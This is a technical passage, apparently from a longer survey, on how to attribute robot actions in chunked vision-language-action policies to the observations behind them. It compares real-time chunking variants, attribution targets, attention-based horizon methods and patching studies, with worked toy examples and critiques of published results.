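In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) use prefix conditioning, which trains the network to continue from actions that are already fixed. During training, they pick a random delay of d steps, give the network the first d actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise, and train it to generate only the rest. On the robot, the network receives the old chunk's next d actions instead. On π0.6, this method cut latency from 135 to 108 milliseconds, with similar success and speed at building boxes and making espresso.

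Prefix conditioning also makes attribution easier. In our example, only five old actions enter the new call, compared with 25 in the original method, and they enter as an ordinary input that we can swap or differentiate with respect to. In the original method, the old chunk enters through the sampling procedure, so a gradient through one pass of the network misses it. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) trains a model with a softer window beyond the prefix. The length of that window is a design choice, so we can't determine from the delay alone how many old actions shaped a chunk.

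### A chain of ancestors

With real-time chunking, each command still comes from a single chunk, and the weights from the previous section would give the newest call 100%. But the previous chunk influenced the newest one, just as an earlier chunk influenced the previous one. One executed action can therefore depend on a long series of earlier chunks.

A toy model shows how quickly their influence might fade. Suppose each plan is half new evidence and half the previous plan:

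plan₀ = 0.5·evidence₀ + 0.5·plan₋₁ = 0.5·evidence₀ + 0.25·evidence₋₁ + 0.125·evidence₋₂ + …

The halves are invented. The experiments above measured success, speed and smoothness, and none of these tells us what share of a plan carries over. With d = 5 and h = 25 at 50 Hz, calls are half a second apart, which gives these ages:

| Observation | Weight | Age at first executed action | Age at last executed action |
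|---|---|---|---|
| Newest call | 0.5 | 0.10 s | 0.58 s |
| One call back | 0.25 | 0.60 s | 1.08 s |
| Two calls back | 0.125 | 1.10 s | 1.58 s |
| All earlier calls | 0.125 | 1.60 s or more | 2.08 s or more |

Inheritance makes the evidence behind each action half a second older on average. It also delays corrections. If somebody moves the mug from 6 to 7 cm, the first plan made after that aims for 6.5 cm, the next for 6.75 cm and the one after that for 6.875 cm. The lagging arm in the previous section had the same weights, but its lag came from the motors. Here the plan itself aims short of the mug, so even a perfectly stiff arm would stop short.

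Real policies don't mix plans this evenly. Near an obstacle, the noise sampled in one call may send the arm left, and the following chunks go left because their first actions already do. The older call then accounts for nearly all of the choice of side but perhaps very little of the exact distance to the obstacle, so a single weight per call can't represent its influence on both.

Old actions also affect the new chunk by moving the arm, as they do with plain switching. To isolate the inherited part, we can rerun the newest call with the same image and noise but a different old chunk, and measure how much the executed positions change. This requires logging the full chunks and the delay estimate that the call received.

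SmoothRL deals with the same dependence in reinforcement learning, where a second network, the critic, estimates how well a chunk will turn out. The Astribot team gives the critic the old actions that are still running, because those actions move the arm before the new chunk takes over. When the team updates the policy, it treats the old actions as fixed and changes only the part of the new chunk that the robot executed.

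### Designs that change the chain

Sendai and colleagues add a small correction network that runs at every control step. It receives the newest observation, the action that the large model had planned for this step, the action's position in the chunk and, in the larger version, some of the large model's internal features. Its output is added to the planned action:

command = planned action + correction

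The correction network had 32 million parameters and the main model had 450 million. The correction network raised success on LIBERO's spatial tasks from 64.4% to 84.2% with an execution horizon of 40 and a delay of 10.

Credit for a command has to be shared between the large model, which plans from an older image, and the small network, which corrects the plan using a newer one. The command is the sum of the planned action and the correction, but the sizes of these two terms can be a misleading measure of their influence. Suppose the planned action is 3 cm, the right one is 4 cm, and the correction is +1 cm. If the plan had been 2 cm, an ideal correction would have been +2 cm, and the command would still have been 4 cm. The plan supplied three quarters of the command, yet changing it would have made no difference. To measure the plan's influence, we have to change the planned action and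 let the correction network respond. In practice, the plan probably still has some influence, since success with corrections was 89.2% with a horizon of 10 and no delay.

Wang and colleagues keep a single model but train it to handle the mismatch between old actions and new images. While the model computes the next chunk, the robot executes actions based on an earlier image, and those actions may no longer suit the scene in the new image. Their method, REMAC, leaves the first d positions out of the training penalty, with d chosen at random, and gradually replaces demonstrated actions in the training input with the model's own predictions. The training adjusts a small set of extra weights, at most 1.5% of the model. On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, success rose from 45.1% to 77.9%, compared with only 42.8% when the extra weights were added without the new training.

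In REMAC, a new chunk can be attributed to the old chunk and the delay estimate as well as the newest image, because all three are inputs to the call. The old chunk has an unusually large role because generation starts from its leftover actions, with zeros in the remaining positions, whereas other flow policies start from random noise. After the first call, any difference between two chunks must therefore come from the image, the old chunk or the delay estimate, not from a fresh noise draw.

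Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, try to give the policy an up-to-date observation. A small network uses the old image and the actions that will run during the delay to predict the arm's state and the visual features at the handover. The policy is unchanged and plans from that predicted moment, so the robot executes the chunk from position 0. *VLASH* (2025) had predicted only the arm's state and kept the old image.

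With π0.5 on LIBERO and a delay of 20 steps, FutureRTC succeeded in 88.5% of attempts, real-time chunking in 73.7% and plain switching in 68.3%. The gain looks far larger in an ablation with the smaller SmolVLA model, from 0.7% to 69.4%, because the baseline there executed chunks predicted from old images starting at position 0, without skipping the actions that were already past. Plain switching, which skips them, reached 56.2% with the same model.

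Here, attribution must also account for the prediction network. If it predicts the wrong position for the mug, the policy can respond correctly to its input and still miss. The old actions also matter because they determine how the network shifts the visual features, as does the first image of the episode, which the network uses to fill in areas that the arm had been hiding. An action's position in the chunk no longer equals the age of its observation, since the action at position 0 is based on an image that is d steps old. If somebody nudges the mug during the delay, the network has no input that reflects the change.

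In some designs, the actions from a single call depend on more than one observation. In PACT-VLA, the policy generates four complete chunks from one image and then uses an image taken d − 1 steps later to choose among them. The later image affects the robot's behaviour only to the extent that the four chunks differ. On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, this method raised success to 77.2%, compared with 62.2% for real-time chunking.

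*πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026) spreads the denoising of each action over several calls. Every call performs one denoising step on a buffer of unfinished actions, releases the ones that are ready and adds fresh noise at the end of the buffer. With a buffer of 16 actions and a delay of two steps, an action passes through six or seven denoising steps, each in a different call. Each call uses new joint readings, but the visual features come from an older image and change only when the slower vision model finishes. An action therefore has no single observation age, and we would need to log the inputs to all of those calls to trace it.

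## Should an explanation target the chunk, the executed part or one action?

An input gradient explains one output number, but a chunk contains hundreds. We first have to pick one number or combine several into one, which is called the attribution target. For the mug robot, the target could be the closing command alone, the whole approach or the distance the gripper travels. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same image.

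### The table of derivatives

SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, outputs 50 actions of seven numbers each, as *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) describes. Three of the numbers are changes in position, three are changes in rotation and one is the gripper command, which makes 350 outputs per chunk. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. The full table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, would have about 53 million entries for one such image:

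J[i, k, p] = ∂a_{i,k} / ∂x_p

a_{i,k} is the k-th number of the action at position i, and x_p is one input value. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs, so filling the table takes 350 passes. In a flow policy, each pass goes back through all the denoising steps, with the starting noise held fixed.

It is much cheaper to reduce the chunk to one number first, for example a weighted sum:

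S = Σ w_{i,k} · a_{i,k}

The gradient of S is the same weighted sum of the table's rows, and computing it takes only one pass. The weights determine what the explanation covers. A single weight of 1 selects one number at one position, weights on the executed positions select the executed part, and equal weights everywhere select the whole chunk. With an inference delay, the executed part starts at position d, so taking the first h positions would include some actions the robot never executed.

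Weighting all outputs equally is a problem when they have different units. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), each of a chunk's 30 steps has 26 numbers for each of two arms and eight for the body, so the chunk has 1,800 numbers. The changes in gripper pose are in centimetres and radians per step, while the joint and hand targets are absolute. Normalising the outputs lets them be added, but each output's weight then depends on how much it varied in the training data, which may have little to do with how much it matters for the task.

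We can also target a physical quantity, such as how far the gripper moves sideways during the executed part, or how far it closes at time 7. *Flex-π* has a binary gripper command on LIBERO and a continuous one on its real robot. A binary command has a slope of zero except where it flips, so we have to take the gradient of the value before rounding. We can also use that value to estimate when the gripper will close. Suppose the value rises from 0.2 at position 5 to 0.8 at position 6, and the gripper closes at 0.5. If a slightly larger mug outline raises both values by 0.06, the gripper closes 0.06/0.6, or a tenth of a step, earlier.

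### When the effects cancel

In an invented example, a chunk of four actions lifts the gripper over an obstacle and lowers it again. The obstacle in the image has height x, and the four vertical movements are x, x, −x and −x. Their slopes with respect to x are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so every action depends on the obstacle, but the gradient of their mean is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0. A saliency map of the mean action, which colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, would leave the obstacle blank.

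The result changes if the same movement is written as absolute targets.

| Target | Slope with step-wise deltas | Slope with absolute targets |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Position 1 | +1 | +2 |
| Position 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Position 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean of all four outputs | 0 | +1 |
| Height after two steps | +2 | +2 |
| Height after four steps | 0 | 0 |

How the actions are written changes the mean but not the heights. The mean of the deltas is zero, which correctly shows only that the obstacle doesn't change the gripper's final height. If the robot executes only the first two actions before it replans, the useful figure is +2.

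Feng and colleagues write the conversion from step-wise deltas to targets as multiplication by a triangular matrix of ones, which adds up the deltas up to each step. The same matrix converts the derivatives. Averaging four absolute targets is therefore equivalent to weighting the four deltas 4, 3, 2 and 1, so earlier movements count more.

To explain a displacement, we should therefore add up the executed outputs if they are step-wise deltas, and take only the last executed output if they are absolute targets or chunk-wise deltas. With absolute targets, we also have to subtract the starting position. Gripper commands are often absolute even when the arm's are relative, so a single position is usually a better target for them than a sum over time.

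To find out whether a chunk depends on a feature at all, we can compute each output's slope separately and then combine their sizes. In the example, the root mean square of the four slopes is 1. This normally requires one pass per output, but random signs can reduce the number of passes. If we weight each output by +1 or −1 by coin toss and take the gradient of the weighted sum, the square of that gradient is on average the sum of the squared slopes, here 4. One draw can still give zero, but averaging 20 draws would give a rough estimate with 20 passes instead of 350.

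### Two published choices

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, wanted to measure how much a robot's actions depend on the object it is supposed to handle. They averaged the actions in the predicted chunk to get a mean action u, and used this target:

s = u · û, where û = u/|u| is held fixed

The gradient shows changes to which pixels would make the mean action longer in its current direction. The score is the share of the total gradient magnitude that falls on the object's pixels.

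Averaging before differentiating allows the cancellation described above. It also includes actions that never run, since the robot in these tests executed only five actions before replanning. Holding û fixed makes practically no difference, because the derivative of the length |u| is the same expression. The target is therefore the length of the mean action, which hardly responds to steering. If the mean action is 1 cm forward and a shift of the mug in the image adds 0.1 cm to the left, the length grows by only 0.5%, and its derivative with respect to the shift is zero at the starting point.

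The STAR method carries information from earlier layers of the network into the last ones during inference. With π0.5, it raised the object's share of the gradient on all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. The target was the same with and without STAR, so we can compare the two shares, but a higher share could mean a stronger dependence on the object or less cancellation between positions.

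A second test makes the first reading more plausible. Zhao and colleagues covered the object with the image's average colour and measured how far the internal state of the action expert's last layer moved. It moved by 5.6% of its size without STAR and by 8.7% with STAR. Covering other areas of about the same size had a smaller effect. Opposite changes can't cancel out in a distance as they can in a mean, but this distance describes an internal state rather than the action itself. The attention maps looked nearly the same with and without STAR, so anyone relying on them would have missed the change.

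*Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restricts its target to the executed part of the chunk. Its method, AtVLA, samples four chunks and measures how much their translations disagree over the first h actions, where h is the number of commands executed before the next call. If the disagreement is large, which happens in about 30% of calls, the model uses attention to choose one region of the image, zooms in on it and predicts again.

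To find the region, AtVLA averages the attention weights over attention heads and three of the ten denoising steps, then multiplies the results through all 18 layers, a procedure called attention rollout. It then averages the rows for the first h action tokens and arranges the result as a 16 × 16 map of the image. Because attention weights are never negative, the actions can't cancel each other out in the average, but the map also can't show whether a region pushed the gripper left or right.

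The map is also a biased measure of what the model uses, because Cui and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the attention of the near-term action tokens into a region that annotators marked as relevant. The penalty makes sense for a zoom function, and the full system raised average success on LIBERO from 94.2% to 98.4%. But when the map falls on the right object, this is partly due to the penalty, which makes the map weaker evidence about causes.

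### A loss over the whole chunk

The patching study by Wulff and Cangelosi uses the model's prediction error as its target. They took 10,000 random time steps from LIBERO-10, a set of demonstrations for ten long tasks, and changed only the instruction. They substituted synonyms or more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, named objects that were not in the scene, or left the instruction empty. They then restored clean activations in the action expert one layer at a time, just after each layer's attention step.

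If M is the prediction error, the measured effect and its gradient estimate are:

effect = M(clean activation restored) − M(corrupted run)

estimate = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · ∇M

M is the flow-matching loss, the squared difference between the velocity the network predicts and the velocity that leads to the demonstrated chunk. It covers all positions, so a layer that affects only the end of the chunk can score as highly as one that affects the next movement. The network's input during this test is a mixture of noise and the demonstrated chunk, whereas a deployed policy starts from noise alone. The loss therefore measures one denoising prediction rather than the finished action.

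Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models, particularly layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7. GR00T receives information from its language and vision backbone in every second layer, and its effects followed the same alternating pattern. GR00T was more sensitive to changed nouns, while π0.5 was more sensitive to changed verbs. Naming an absent object affected GR00T about as much as using a synonym did, which suggests that its choice of object depended on the image.

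The study also measured how similar the internal representations remained when the instruction changed. In GR00T, reversing directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects on prediction error but hardly changed the representations. A small shift in an internal state can therefore accompany a large change in prediction error, which is a reason for caution with distances like the one in the STAR test.

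The table shows the correlations that support the earlier finding that gradient estimates are reliable in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. It covers a subset of layers, and a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Neither of π0.5's correlations for the full set was statistically significant. With reversed directions, the estimates for four of the model's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the real effects were strongly negative. In the study's formula, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation reduced the error, so the gradient estimates for these layers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

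The study attributes the mismatch to nonlinear interactions between layers. The target may contribute too. Suppose the four actions in the obstacle example have errors e_i and slopes s_i. If x changes by Δ, the squared error changes by

2Δ · Σ e_i·s_i + Δ² · Σ s_i²

A gradient captures only the first term. If all four errors are 0.5, that term is zero because the slopes cancel again, but a change of Δ = 1 raises the squared error by 4. The network in this example is linear, so the whole discrepancy comes from squaring. Squaring can't fully explain the π0.5 results, though, because the estimates for GR00T used the same kind of loss and worked well.

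Measuring error against the demonstration also limits what the results show. If the instruction is changed from "left" to "right" and the model correctly goes right, its error rises because the demonstration still goes left. The study can therefore show that language influences the prediction, but not that the model understood it. The paper acknowledges this and suggests testing with a moving robot, which was not done. To explain a particular movement, it would be better to compare the patched chunk with the one the model produced from the clean instruction, and to count only the executed positions.

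### Can we ignore the discarded actions?

If h is fixed and the robot simply switches to each new chunk, the discarded actions never directly affect a command. Exceptions include temporal ensembling and real-time chunking, both discussed above, and software that uses the predicted actions to decide when to replan.

In *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot stops following a chunk where the planned movement slows down, because a slowdown often marks a grasp, a release or another change of phase. For absolute joint targets, the speed at step j is the control frequency times the distance between targets j and j + 1. For deltas, *PACE* calculates it from the length of each translation. It then smooths the speed curve and looks for low points that follow a clearly faster stretch. The robot executes the chunk up to the first such point and discards the rest, or executes the full chunk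 if there is no such point.

The software can recognise a low point only because the speed rises again afterwards, and that rise is in the discarded part. With the default settings for joint targets, the smoothing window covers 11 speeds, five on each side of the current one. Confirming a low point at step r requires the smoothed speed at r + 1, which uses speeds up to r + 6 and therefore targets up to r + 7. So the seven actions after the cut can affect where it falls. Later actions mostly can't, but the rule also requires low points to be at least ten steps apart, so a deeper one slightly later might displace the first if the software keeps the deeper of the two.

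These seven actions don't affect the commands before the cut, so a gradient of the executed part would miss their influence on where the cut falls. A gradient of the execution horizon h would miss it too, because h is a whole number and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. We have to change the discarded actions, rerun the rule and see whether the cut moves.

The position of the cut can affect how often the robot succeeds. On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, PACE raised π0.5's average success from 57.8% with the best fixed horizon to 64.2%. On one of these tasks, it succeeded in 54.6% of attempts with an average horizon of 23.8 steps, compared with 44.0% for a fixed horizon of 24. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the horizon fixed at 50 and changed only the length of the first chunk, which shifts all later replanning times. Choosing the best shift for each task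 gave 93.7% success, and choosing the worst gave 82.5%. Part of this gap is probably chance, since the best and worst of 50 noisy results would differ even if the shift had no effect.

Learned rules can depend on every action in the chunk. In their work on dynamic execution horizons, Zhao and colleagues give a small network the current observation and all H actions, and it chooses how many to execute. The network of Xu and colleagues also receives all the actions, together with image and language features, but makes a series of decisions to continue or stop. With possible horizons of 15, 20, 25 and so on, the probability of stopping at 25 is

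p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃)

where p₁ is the probability of continuing from 15 to 20, p₂ from 20 to 25 and p₃ from 25 to 30. In both designs, we can differentiate the logarithm of the chosen horizon's probability with respect to each discarded action. This is an advantage over PACE, where only interventions work. Li and colleagues describe a further approach, which estimates the value of executing different portions of the same chunk.

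Even chunks that the robot never starts can affect how many actions it executes. The method in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples several chunks from the same observation and measures how widely they vary at each position, using entropy. It then averages the entropy over the first h positions and cuts the chunk where adding one more position would raise this average most, subject to a minimum length.

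Suppose the entropies at six positions are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3. The running averages are 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2, so the largest rise comes after three actions, and the robot executes three. If the last entropy were 9, the last average would be 3, the largest rise would come after five actions, and the robot would execute five. Greater uncertainty at the end of the chunk would make the robot follow it for longer. An explanation that left out the last position would miss why the robot executed five actions. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) also uses several candidate chunks, but chooses how many actions to execute by how well the chunks' predicted consequences agree.

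Training a policy to predict actions that the robot will discard can also improve the ones it executes. Nie and colleagues trained policies with different chunk lengths on six tasks and had the robot execute ten actions each time. Policies trained to predict only those ten had a success rate of 57.2%, compared with 77.9% for policies trained to predict 50. When the robot executed five actions each time, longer chunks mostly made no difference or slightly reduced success. This is an effect of training, so we can't use it to determine what influenced a particular movement.

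### Which target for which question

| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| Why did the gripper close at time 7? | Gripper value for that time, before rounding |
| Why did the arm move left? | Sideways displacement over the executed part |
| Does the plan depend on this object at all? | Size of the slopes, combined over all positions |
| Why did the robot replan at this point? | Execution horizon, recomputed after changing the actions |
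| What shaped an averaged command? | The weighted average, with a separate gradient for each call's image |
| Does this layer carry the instruction into the movement? | Difference from the clean chunk at the executed positions |

The target would be the gripper value in a[7|6] for the mug robot's last command and a displacement for its approach. Averaging over the robot's whole first chunk would mix the two. A single position may be enough to represent the executed part if all the actions in that part are based on the same evidence. *VLA Knows Its Limits* reports that actions within a chunk consistently attend to the same image and language tokens, but equal attention doesn't guarantee equal slopes, as the obstacle example shows. None of these targets measures how much an action contributed to the outcome.

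## Do actions in the same chunk rely on different evidence?

Here, an action relies on a piece of evidence if changing that evidence would change the action. All eight actions in the mug robot's first chunk come from one image, one instruction and one set of joint readings, but they could rely on different parts of that observation. The approach might rely mostly on the joint readings and the grasp mostly on the mug's outline. An explanation of position 0 would then be wrong for position 6, even though one call produced both.

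### Where the positions attend

*VLA Knows Its Limits* examines attention in π0.5 with chunks of 50 actions. Each action token can attend to 768 image tokens, 200 language tokens and the action tokens themselves. The attention weights on the image and language tokens are nearly identical across all 50 actions. This pattern holds across denoising steps and stages of a task, and GR00T N1.5 behaves similarly.

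Attention among the action tokens is much less even and concentrates on the first and last tokens of the chunk, which the paper calls radial action sinks. It stays high for a few positions near each end, then drops sharply and levels out. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the first action serves as an anchor because it has the least accumulated error, and that both ends help successive chunks join smoothly.

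### From attention to an execution horizon

The paper's method, AutoHorizon, uses the attention among action tokens to decide how much of each chunk to execute. It averages this attention over layers and heads and rescales it so that the weights from each position add up to 1. If S[i, j] is the weight that position i gives to position j, the centre of attention for position i is

μ[i] = max(Σ j·S[i, j], μ[i − 1])

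The maximum keeps the centre from moving backwards. AutoHorizon ignores the tenth of positions with the most diffuse attention and finds the first remaining position where the centre advances by less than 0.3. It rounds the centre at that position down and adds 1 to get the number of actions to execute. Suppose the centres for positions 0 to 3 are 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.2. The last advance is 0.1, so AutoHorizon rounds 3.2 down to 3 and adds 1, and the robot executes four actions. AutoHorizon also repeats the calculation from the end of the chunk. If the two counts add up to at least H, the robot executes the whole chunk.

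These are π0.5's success rates on four LIBERO suites with H = 50, in per cent.

| Actions executed | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| 30 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 82.4 |
| 50 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 74.5 | 68.6 |
| Best fixed number found | 96.4 | 97.6 | 93.9 | 91.9 |
| AutoHorizon | 96.5 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 92.1 |

According to the paper, long execution fails because the later actions keep relying on outdated visual features. This would happen with any attention pattern, since the action at position 49 always comes from an image that is 49 steps old. The drop from 94.9% to 71.5% therefore shows the effect of not using a newer image, and it could occur even if attention differed greatly between positions.

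AutoHorizon's success isn't strong evidence for the paper's interpretation of attention either. It beats the best fixed horizon by 0.1 to 0.5 points, but each success rate comes from 750 episodes and has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1 point. Its practical advantage is that users don't have to search for the best horizon. *When to Switch* reports tests of AutoHorizon on a base model that predicted ten actions and normally executed five. With AutoHorizon, it executed 7.1 to 9.5 on average, and success rose by 0.3 points on LIBERO, 0.7 on VLABench (another simulated benchmark) and 2.6 on RoboCasa.

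The paper also interprets declining attention to the sinks as a shift from sensory input towards the model's own previously generated actions. But a flow policy generates all positions together rather than one after another. AutoHorizon also rescales the attention among action tokens to add up to 1, so we can't tell from its numbers whether a position attends less to the image.

### Equal attention with unequal effects

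In one attention layer, position i receives

o_i = Σ S[i, p]·v_p

where v_p is the content of image token p. If the weights are the same at every position, they all receive the same o. What the network does with o also depends on the position's own state, so the action is a different function of o at each position.

Suppose every position in the mug robot's chunk uses the distance to the mug, 6 cm, and follows the same rule of advancing 1 cm per step until the gripper reaches the mug, then closing. If the mug were 7 cm away, the action at position 6 would change from "close" to "7 cm" and the other seven would stay the same. If it were 3 cm away, the actions at positions 3, 4 and 5 would change. All eight positions attend equally to the mug, but which of them rely on its distance depends on how far we move it.

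Averaging over attention heads can also hide differences. If one head attends to the mug from position 0 and to the plate from position 40, and another head does the opposite, their average is the same for both positions.

Evidence can also reach an action through other action tokens. Suppose position 20 gives no attention weight to the mug but 40% to position 0, which gave 50% to the mug one layer earlier. Multiplying these weights gives position 20 an indirect weight of 20% on the mug. Such information can travel in both directions along the chunk in π0.5, but only from earlier to later positions in SmolVLA, where each action token attends only to itself and earlier ones.

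The sinks could easily relay information, since many positions attend to them, but they might also carry very little. The first language token in π0.5 also attracts an unusually large share of attention, and the paper describes it as largely redundant. Blocking attention to the first and last action tokens and measuring the change at the other positions would help to show whether the sinks relay information.

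### Can the instruction reach an action through the image?

To test whether language matters, *VLA Knows Its Limits* sets π0.5's attention to all language tokens to zero and rescales the remaining weights. It concludes that this generally reduces performance only slightly. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) instead gave π0.5 an empty prompt and ran 500 episodes for each suite and condition. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after each change.

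| Suite | Language masked, H = 10 | Language masked, H = 50 | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.1 → 97.7 | 94.9 → 92.8 | 91.0 → 55.0 |
| Object | 98.8 → 99.5 | 97.1 → 93.7 | 91.0 → 31.6 |
| Goal | 97.2 → 96.1 | 92.7 → 81.7 | 92.6 → 5.8 |
| LIBERO-10 | 90.4 → 91.3 | 91.2 → 79.6 | 86.4 → 56.6 |

Masking lowers success only slightly with the shorter chunks, but with H = 50 and ten executed actions, success drops by more than 10 points on two suites. The paper's masking comparison lists the unmasked H = 50 results under the wrong suites, apparently shifted by one column, so the table above takes them from the paper's main results. This correction also weakens the finding that moving half of the language attention to other tokens can improve success. The paper reports a rise from 91.2% to 94.8% on Spatial, for instance, but the correct starting point is 94.9%.

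An empty prompt reduces success most on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene and the image can't show which one the robot should do. A policy that always did the same task would succeed in 10% of episodes, so the 5.8% success rate with an empty prompt is about what we would expect from a policy with no information about which task to do.

The results are consistent with each other if the image tokens already contain information from the instruction. The backbone processes the image and the instruction together before the action expert reads them. Masking blocks the expert's direct access to the language tokens, but the image tokens may already encode something like "the bowl is the target". An empty prompt removes the instruction before the backbone can mix it into the image tokens. *VLA Knows Its Limits* proposes the same explanation for its masking result.

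Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and π0.5 completed 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the true instruction. Adding a single direction to the backbone's activations at the instruction's positions in layer 2 raised the number completed to 113, while a random direction of the same size gave 6. Edits at layer 5 also worked, but an earlier pilot found no effect at layers 9 and 13. Information from the instruction therefore seems to leave the instruction's tokens in the early layers. It could go to the image tokens or directly to the action expert, which reads the backbone at every layer, but masking should block the direct route.

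In X-VLA, a smaller flow-matching model, Grant and colleagues found that the instruction spreads into the image tokens, so their edit had to cover those as well. Mixing is a plausible explanation for π0.5, but it hasn't been tested directly. We could block attention to the instruction from the image tokens inside the backbone, from the action tokens, or from both. If mixing explains the results, blocking both should reduce success on LIBERO-Goal to about the empty-prompt level, while blocking only the action tokens' attention should reduce it much less.

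Once the backbone has combined visual and verbal evidence, an action can use the instruction while attending only to image tokens, so an attention map can't separate the two kinds of evidence.

### What happens when all positions share one average?

Grant and colleagues also removed the differences between positions inside the network. While the robot was acting, they replaced the action tokens' activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions at one layer at a time. In one version, they reconstructed each token separately. In the other, they averaged the activations over all action tokens, reconstructed the average and wrote it to every position. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

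| Model | No change | Separate reconstructions | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

For π0.5, the fair comparison is between 81% success with separate reconstructions and 3% with the averaged version, because reconstruction alone already lowers success. Changing the number of active features in the autoencoder did not fix the averaged version's low success rate. In a further test on two layers of π0.5, the averaged version succeeded in 13 of 480 episodes, compared with 314 for separate reconstructions.

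Grant and colleagues conclude that the action tokens of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT carry information about the phase of the task, such as approaching or finishing, and that averaging the tokens destroys this information. But OpenVLA-OFT uses 56 tokens for eight actions of seven numbers each, so averaging mixes sideways movement with rotation and gripper commands as well as early actions with late ones.

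In π0.5, averaging also removes the information about each position's noise, ε. The network predicts A − ε, so the state at each position has to carry information about its own ε. After averaging, later layers lack the information to remove the right noise at each position, and each action would keep a random offset. Grant and colleagues derive a similar offset for activations copied from another run. Extending their result to averages is an inference, but if it holds, π0.5 would fail this test even if all positions relied on the same evidence.

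X-VLA and GR00T are also flow policies, yet they seem to tolerate averaging. This may be because of how the activations were written back. Suppose three positions have activations 2, 4 and 6. Replacement writes the average, 4, to all three. Residual write-back keeps the original activations and adds only the change that an edit makes to the reconstruction. If that change is +1, the activations become 3, 5 and 7. Without an edit, they stay at 2, 4 and 6. The differences between positions remain in both cases, so high success with residual write-back doesn't show that the model can work without them.

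In single test settings, switching from replacement to residual write-back raised the averaged version's success rate from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. Grant and colleagues give no residual result for π0.5. They state that all the averaged results in their main comparison used replacement, but the averages of 82.6% for GR00T and 80.4% for X-VLA are hard to reconcile with the 2.0% and 3.3% that replacement gave in the single settings. Elsewhere, they write that these models tolerate averaging as long as the write-back is residual. The table is therefore not a safe basis for concluding that these models' positions are interchangeable.

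SmolVLA's result has a different problem. For technical reasons, the researchers changed only what one part of each layer adds to the running activation. The rest passed through unchanged, and the differences between positions could also survive there.

In π0.5's backbone, averaging over the tokens in the same way at layers 14 to 17 unexpectedly left success at 60–85%, compared with 87.5% without any change. Averaging at layers 0 to 12 reduced success to zero. The action expert apparently gets most of the spatial detail it needs from earlier layers. A map of attention to particular image tokens in the last few layers may therefore look meaningful but have little to do with the action.

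### Why later actions are less accurate

*When to Switch* measures prediction error at each position in the chunk. It feeds observations from VLABench demonstrations to fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and compares the predicted actions with the demonstrated ones. Errors grow towards the end of the chunk, whether it has 10 or 20 actions. They are generally larger where the demonstration switches from one subskill to the next, such as from approaching to grasping, and the difference is greater with 20-action chunks. An algorithm located the switches from abrupt changes in the actions. In a check against the program that generated the demonstrations, 82% of the switches it found were within three steps of a real one.

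Every prediction in this test starts from a demonstrated state, so drift of the arm during execution can't explain the growth. The growth also doesn't show that later positions use less evidence, because demonstrators who start from the same image can act differently later on. Suppose half of them close the gripper at step 12 and half at step 16. At step 5 everyone is still approaching. At step 14 only half have closed the gripper, so even a model that used every pixel perfectly could not match them all.

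Some of the error comes from how the model uses its evidence. *When to Switch* proposes RACE, which predicts how close each position is to a switch and feeds these scores into the action expert. The backbone stays frozen, so the expert works from the same image and language features as before. But errors at switches fell, particularly near the end of the chunk, and success with 20-action chunks rose from 28.1% to 33.0%. With randomly placed switches as training labels, success was only 28.5%, so the added parameters don't explain the gain. The features must have contained information about timing that ordinary fine-tuning had not fully used.

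The scores also allow interventions on individual positions. Shifting the scores by one step moved the predicted gripper switches in the same direction and lowered success to about 30%. So actions in one chunk can respond to position-specific signals, although RACE had added these signals and trained the model to use them.

The age of the observation doesn't fully determine how well a position in the chunk works, either. As mentioned earlier, executing 20 of 40 predicted actions worked better than executing 20 of 20, although the observations were the same ages. The executed actions may have benefited from being further from the end of the chunk, or the longer training target may have improved the whole model.

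### Covering part of the image

A more direct test would cover one region of the image and measure the change at every position separately. Grant and colleagues flipped, rotated and cropped camera images in more than 6,000 episodes, but success rates for whole episodes combine the effects of all positions and many model calls. Instead, we can take a single logged observation and compute

D_i(R) = average of |a_i(image with R covered, ε) − a_i(original image, ε)|

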